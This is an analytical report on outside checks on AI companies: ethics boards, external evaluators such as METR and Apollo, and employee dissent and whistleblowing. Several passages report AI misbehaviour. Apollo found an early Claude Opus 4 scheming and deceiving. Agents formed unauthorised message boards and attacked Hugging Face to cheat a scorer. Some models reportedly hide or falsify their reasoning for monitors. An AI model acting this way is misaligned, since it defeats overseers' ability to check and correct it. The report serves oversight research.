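The technical failures probably caused the delays, and the weak business case probably made the last one indefinite. If the filters and age checks had worked in January, OpenAI would most likely have launched adult mode over its council's unanimous objection. The ethical case against the feature still affected the outcome, because a 12% error rate is a serious problem only if somebody insists on keeping children out. But employees, regulators and the families suing OpenAI insisted on that too, not only the council.

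### Axon's ethics board

Axon, formerly Taser, makes stun guns and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board that was better designed than most. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings and research and produced its reports, according to the centre's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. The members therefore had staff who did not work for Axon, and could publish.

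In June 2019, after a year of work, Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, partly because it performed unequally across races and genders. Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its products, according to Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). Its chief executive, Rick Smith, credited the board's recommendation, but Complex also quoted him on the technology's limitations and on his promise not to sell it on body cameras "at this time". The product did not yet work well, and some customers could not have bought it, since San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition a month earlier. Axon would likely have delayed the product anyway, but the board probably led it to make a public commitment.

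That commitment lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial of face recognition on body cameras in partnership with Axon (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Barry Friedman, the board's former chair and by then an outsider, complained that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado.

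The board had broken up over a proposed drone that carried a Taser, for police to use in situations where they might otherwise fire a gun. Axon asked the board to consider the idea in 2021. The members discussed it for more than a year and in May 2022 voted 8–4 against even a small pilot. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) explains that they also drew up safeguards because they expected that Axon might go ahead anyway.

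Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, nine days later, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would be installed in schools in advance and linked to surveillance cameras. Axon had never asked the board about such a use. Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation with members that the board's operating principles required. Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June.

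Axon halted the Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The vote had not stopped Smith, but the public resignations and the wider outcry over armed drones in schools did so within days. The members could then publish their reasons without Axon's agreement, and they did in a January 2023 report announced by Policing Project (2023).

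The resignations stopped the project for a time, but they also allowed Axon to replace the board with a less public council. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon was still exploring armed drones and had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of military drones, although it had not shipped a Taser drone to anyone. One of Axon's own executive vice presidents led the new council, which advised on a limited number of products a year. The Markup found no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

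### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April. The council's eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as face recognition and fairness, and Google planned to publish a summary.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google then told the news site Vox that the council could not work as intended and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

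Employee pressure almost certainly led Google to dissolve the council, since Google had announced it only nine days earlier and no cost or technical problem had arisen. But the council had never met, and dissolving it changed no product. James's supporters could fairly argue that a company used by people of every political view needs advisers who disagree with its staff. Google had picked the members itself and had not explained its choices well enough for either side to trust them.

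### Proposals for better boards

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier break the problem into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. They do not recommend one model for every company. A company that wants help interpreting its principles needs a different board from one that wants a check on releases.

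Facebook, now Meta, set up a more independent body, the Oversight Board, to rule on individual posts. It funded the board through a $130 million trust so that managers could not cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. Meta must follow these rulings, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's broader policy recommendations. An AI company could adopt the same duty to respond without giving its advisers a veto. Such a duty would, for example, have required the company that overruled a unanimous council in January 2026 to explain its decision publicly.

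The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) stressed the importance of a diverse membership and of not limiting the board's scope unnecessarily. The drone dispute supported the second point, because Axon got a year of advice on a narrow police pilot and then announced a much larger plan that the advice did not cover.

Axon also broke its promise to consult the board and faced no formal penalty. A contract could provide one, for instance by letting members publish their advice immediately if the company announces a product without consulting them. The company would then have a reason to consult them on time, and members would not have to resign to be heard.

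The usual objection to making advisers independent is that they would lose access. A company shows advisers unreleased products because it expects them to keep quiet, and it will probably show less to people who can publish whenever they like. The members who resigned from Axon's board had valued their "unparalleled view" of the products police suppliers were considering. They lost that view when they left, and Friedman had to criticise the Edmonton trial from outside.

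But how much advisers lose by being independent depends on what the company needs from them. Anthropic announced plans to give evaluators more access even after METR criticized its risk report. A narrow task can also reduce that loss. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes an independent group that guides how the company reviews and communicates new mathematical results, including those of an unreleased model. OpenAI needs mathematicians to believe those results, so it has a strong reason to show the group its work. A council on well-being has less to offer a company that wants to launch a feature the council's members oppose.

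Being close to the company does not guarantee a council influence either. An executive led Axon's second council, which published nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever changed a product.

Some former members of Axon's first board concluded that no ethics board would be enough, however it was designed. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". One safeguard the board had proposed would have required police agencies to get legislators' approval before using a Taser drone. That would have given a veto to elected officials, whom Axon could not remove.

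## External evaluators and the access they are given

External evaluators test a company's models or examine its records, so they can give executives evidence that an advisory council seldom has. Most need the company's permission for this access, and they cannot make the company act on what they find.

### A test before release as a transaction

When a developer invites outsiders to test an unreleased model, the evaluators see things that nobody else outside the company can, and the developer gets expert help and can more credibly say it was careful. How much the public gains depends on the terms, such as which version of the model the evaluators receive and who can edit their report.

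METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has been open about the terms of its access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about some incidents during internal use. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary.

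METR informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public material, so METR told readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. The warning was justified, because such a right can affect what an evaluator writes even if the company never uses it.

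METR also depended on OpenAI for some of its evidence. METR's main measurement was unreliable because the model cheated on so many tasks. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Government institutes also work under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models before and after release. Later that year it tested models jointly with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Both institutes can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which a charity cannot, but they are not regulators and cannot stop a release.

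| | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | UK and US institutes (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with OpenAI | Contract with Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Version tested | Final version and a "railfree" one | Early version | Unreleased models and, in some tests, prototype safeguards |
| Who published | METR, with OpenAI's approval | Anthropic, in its safety report | The institutes and the companies |

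In every column the developer could release the model whatever the evaluator found.

Testing a model early leaves more time to fix it, but the developer may then change it so much that the results no longer apply. Testing the final version avoids that problem, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before its launch. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot assess by testing the model alone. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

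### How often companies act on the findings

In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock and co-authors published a survey of people who audit algorithms. Ali and colleagues report that 80% of the auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. This is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so an auditor who made twenty recommendations and saw one rejected would count towards it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey among people who test frontier models. The closest later evidence is a review by Deng and colleagues, who found that companies had begun to involve outsiders such as users and subject experts, often with friction. Their review covers people doing ethics work inside companies, so it can't be used to update the 80% figure.

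Companies do accept some findings. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US institute had found security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a flaw serious enough that the company restructured part of its safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, but they include specific faults and repairs.

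An evaluator can also get a company to revise its claims. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a second received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version. METR's comments probably contributed to the changes, though Anthropic's staff may have already planned some of them.

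Anthropic and OpenAI could make all of these changes without giving up a launch. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, asked for a larger concession.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo in 2025 to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage-related behaviour. It wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Notes on Claude 4 system card*. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally", TechCrunch reported in *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude*.

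Anthropic published the advice in its *System Card* (2025) when it launched the finished model that May. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing such reports late or not at all, so Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing an unflattering result.

Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had tested. It wrote that its own tests of similar versions had found much the same problem, which it blamed largely on the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt (the text a deployer writes to set up the model). Anthropic reported that further training had largely solved the problem.

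The release that followed does not show whether Apollo's warning changed Anthropic's plans. Apollo may have persuaded Anthropic that the fault was serious enough to need more work, or Anthropic's staff may have already known about the fault and planned to fix it, in which case Apollo only confirmed their results. Developers routinely keep training early versions, so the fact that the model changed does not favour either explanation. A training plan or internal message dated before Apollo's report might settle the question.

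It would also help to know what Apollo thought of the finished model. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final tests. Because it had not, Anthropic decided for itself whether it had answered Apollo's objection. It may have thought its own tests were sufficient, and a second outside test takes time.

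### Six days inside OpenAI

Outsiders got much deeper access after the Hugging Face break-in. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They appear to have been looking mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

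*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack and the terms on which the three studied it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let them investigate seven questions, including one it had added. It planned to have them on its premises for two days but invited them back twice.

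| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | How complete the records were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of message-board activity |

The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, but only late on the last day of the first visit. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

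The investigators got more records partly because they kept writing down what was missing. After the first visit they proposed a broader set of data, but told OpenAI they could proceed without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI at first chose to proceed without it, which was faster. When the investigators wrote in their second draft that they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI checked the estimate, agreed, and gathered a much fuller set. OpenAI deserves credit for that. The episode also suggests that an evaluator's best bargaining tool may be the right to tell readers what it could not check.

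Six days was still very short for an incident of this size. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, do most of the reading because the transcripts were so long. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

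OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies or how training had produced the behaviour. METR believes that a full investigation should trace the causes of the behaviour and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

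OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. Apart from omissions they noted, the investigators were satisfied that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen.

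A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes, and a law requiring it if companies would not grant it voluntarily. The comparison is fair on scope, since airlines do not decide which questions crash investigators may ask.

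The investigation clearly changed what the public knew, but it is harder to connect to a decision. OpenAI had slowed its frontier development before the report came out, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work, so they may have influenced November's stricter safety requirements. But OpenAI's engineers were studying the same incident at the same time, and they knew more about the systems involved.

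### What evaluators give up for access

METR has described the drawbacks of depending on a company's goodwill. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. But any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and all of them could remove or anonymise information about themselves.

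METR admitted that its need for good relationships had influenced both these rules and its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a company's redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The Hugging Face investigators also admitted that they had made some decisions about the draft partly because they worried that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

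The most troubling of these concessions is that a company can withdraw without announcing it. If companies can leave when they expect a bad verdict, the published verdicts will make the industry look better than it is, even if every evaluator is honest. All four companies stayed in this pilot, but readers of a later report might not know which companies had dropped out.

Getting access to companies is a bigger problem for METR than money. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That could pay for many more evaluators, but companies could still refuse to let them in. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use models free of charge, including about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits during the Hugging Face investigation.

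An evaluator could turn down such terms and work from outside. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, three of them done without any involvement from the developer. All three covered Chinese models with public weights, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, so METR did not need permission. Outsiders who want to test a closed model without the developer's help have to wait until it launches, when it is too late to advise against the release.

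They would also miss most of what happens inside. In spring 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood staff later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Finding those weaknesses lawfully from outside would have been very hard.

Restricted access therefore seems worth accepting, provided the evaluator can disclose the restrictions. Even redacted information is valuable, and a company that learns of a gap in its monitoring has good reason to fix it. A favourable report deserves more caution because the reader cannot see what the company withheld.

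Evaluators also need employees who will answer their questions. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said they were fired because of their dealings with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would follow a model through training and internal use instead of first examining it shortly before launch. Such evaluators might have noticed the unauthorised message boards in May, two months before the attack.

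Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if the findings had little effect on decisions. It proposed that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove in public. This would also make influence easier to trace, because a company could not quietly change a claim it had published before the test.

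Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The fee and the partnership both give Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and those pilots would be a better test of its promise.

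OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo and two other evaluators have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers all four good choices, but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms do not give them the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may extend their access later.

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less. President Trump used the voluntary accord to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC found that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. A company could do what the accord asks by hiring a consultant for a narrow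 review. OpenAI may therefore have met the accord but not, as Mowshowitz argues, Altman's pledge.

By late November, Anthropic had named one evaluator that it would pay, and OpenAI had signed four agreements. That is real progress in two months. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had earlier stated that METR had only informal pilots with companies and no formal commitments on access. But Mowshowitz wrote twelve days after OpenAI signed, which was too soon to tell whether an embedded evaluator could delay a launch.

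### Audits required by law

Illinois has passed a law that requires annual audits from 2028. Because the audits are mandatory, a developer cannot quietly withdraw when it expects an unfavorable result. But a legal requirement does not guarantee a good audit, which also depends on who chooses the auditor and which records the auditor can demand.

Annual audits are too infrequent to examine most models before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks, and an annual auditor might examine both after customers had been using them for months. The auditor could still check whether the company had followed its own safety framework for each release. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so evidence that one had not could interest the state's attorney general as well as the company's board.

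## Resignation, public dissent and whistleblowing

An employee who thinks a release is dangerous can argue with colleagues, resign, or take the concern outside the company. An insider becomes a whistleblower by disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a director, a regulator or a reporter.

### An insider's choices

The table lists an employee's main choices, starting with the least risky.

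| Choice | Who learns what | How soon it could affect a release | What the insider may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to a manager | Colleagues hear the full technical case | The same day | Goodwill, promotion |
| Use a formal dissent channel | Senior officials or directors get a written report | Days to months | Anonymity, if the details identify the author |
| Resign quietly | Colleagues learn who left, but often not why | Seldom, unless the person is hard to replace | Salary, unvested shares, access |
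| Speak publicly | Everyone hears an opinion, with few confidential details | Days, if customers or politicians react | Career prospects, friendships, sometimes shares |
| Tell a regulator | A few officials see documents | Usually months | The job, even where the law forbids retaliation |
| Talk to the press | Readers see the evidence but may not know the source | Days | The job, and possibly a lawsuit over secrets |

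The order is only approximate, because a legally protected report to a regulator may be safer than a signed post on social media.

An internal objection can change a release fastest, because the employee can show the evidence to people with the power to act. It can also fail without anyone outside noticing. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the lawmakers, who cite The New York Times, executives answered that slower testing would put the release dates at risk.

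In October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran that test, so better monitoring in the spring might not have caught it. But the two employees had identified a real weakness, and the executives apparently cared more about the release schedule.

A formal dissent channel lets employees take objections past their managers. Since 1971, US diplomats have been able to use the State Department's channel to send criticism of a policy to senior officials. AI companies tend to use hotlines or a designated official. California requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, to send those employees monthly updates, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors could still receive a routine quarterly report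 after the launch it concerned. OpenAI, for example, launched Astra within a month of its first public warning about the model's cyber capabilities. Anonymity is also hard to keep when only a few people have seen a test result.

An employee who resigns quietly keeps good references but can no longer argue in the meetings where the company decides what to release. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), arguing that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and that those who stay complain less.

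Some people explain their resignation without naming a problem executives could fix. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). An OpenAI researcher left the same week, citing ethical concerns.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred those who signed from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

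Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some bearing his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Anthropic, which had put non-disparagement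 clauses in some severance agreements, said that summer it was removing them too.

Vox's reporting almost certainly caused OpenAI's reversal. The terms had stood for years, and no court or regulator had ordered OpenAI to drop them. The reversal changed employment terms, but no one has shown that it affected a release. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o four days before the first article appeared and did not withdraw it.

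Former employees could now speak more freely about past decisions. In June, Kokotajlo described the test of Bing in India that had skipped the joint safety board. The public learned of the test about a year and a half later, too late to affect it, but such accounts may make executives more careful about the next one.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

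- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them poorly, because these laws deal with illegal acts and governments had not yet regulated many of the dangers. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could also deter staff from speaking to officials. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked Altman for records.

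A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed whistleblower protections among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent. California passed a law on such protections a few months later. The signatories probably helped to put the subject on legislators' agenda, but legislators already had a model in the whistleblower laws covering finance and other industries.

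### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had signed a staff letter calling for slower development.

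The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a licensed copy of a Wall Street Journal report. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni said he raised it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

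On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI fired them.

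OpenAI's research leaders said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reported. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not published details of what the researchers allegedly mishandled.

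The researchers deny leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that The Information's article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Each gave a different account of the explanation they received. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he heard he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

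Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging its sensitive meetings, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could confirm an innocent explanation. But Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and his job required him to talk to METR. OpenAI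 may have sincerely believed that the three researchers mishandled secrets, even though those secrets concerned the design choice the researchers considered dangerous.

A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

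The October dismissals came four weeks after OpenAI launched Astra. The researchers' earlier work on monitoring had not stopped that launch. Koch and two colleagues, all of whom support AI whistleblowers, note in their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI describes Astra as harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. But Balesni had been seeking an agreement between companies, which takes longer than blocking one model.

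The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising those contracts, so it would probably have signed them anyway, but the letter may have made it more embarrassing to back out.

The dismissals could do more damage by making employees afraid to talk to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable as long as employees don't know which conversations OpenAI punished. Clear written rules about what they may share would help. When Anthropic arranged access for METR, it told employees to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

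Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but an employee with no documents cannot rely on Apollo to make a warning public.

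On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, including ones about what the three had shared and with whom, and asked for answers by 13 November. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. As the House minority, Democrats could not subpoena OpenAI on their own. Their questions still made any similar dismissal harder, because OpenAI would have to explain it to lawmakers who were already asking about this one.

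### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, an AI researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had replied in agreement.

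Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had criticised both companies, so he had no obvious financial motive. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He warned about the direction of the whole industry and revealed no specific wrongdoing.

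Pirate Wires later questioned how independently Coxon had acted, reporting that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with him on media appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email seeking to book an interview for 9 September. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Coxon had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

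If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was at least misleading, which would be a fair reason to check his other statements about the campaign. But a firm that arranged interviews the day after he resigned did not necessarily plan the resignation, and Pirate Wires did not dispute his claims about AI. Someone who suddenly receives hundreds of press requests might also accept help simply to handle them.

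Anthropic responded that it had always acknowledged the risks and that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Its position was close to Coxon's proposal, so agreeing with him was less risky for his colleagues than opposing a particular launch would have been.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. Coxon probably made that call more urgent, but he was not its only cause. More than a thousand staff at AI companies had asked for something similar in July, and Coxon said that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. His warning reached an enormous audience, but it did not visibly delay Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released two weeks after he left.

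### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

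The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests that reward them in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading models' reasoning to catch this, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it. A reassuring test result could then be weak evidence that a model is safe.

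Mills's report is good evidence of a serious internal dispute, but not of what most employees think. Two dozen sources are a lot for one story, but Mills did not say how many worked at either company, and some who described the debates were outsiders. Anthropic alone has thousands of employees, and people who want development to slow down may be more willing to speak to a reporter.

Unlike most leaks, this one came while the companies could still decide not to release the models, so the employees' objections could affect that decision. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Both companies had adopted these measures before the article appeared, so it did not cause them.

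The employees might also win the argument over public release without getting the safety they want. One option under debate was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Customers then couldn't misuse the models directly, but the company could still use them to write code and do research, and fewer outsiders could see what went wrong. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since unreleased models took part in it.

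Politicians responded quickly. Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That morning, before the market opened, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, though nobody has shown that the article was the reason. Now that the company is listed, an employee's warning could cost colleagues money within hours, which may make dissent less welcome even when it is correct.

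### Who the law protects

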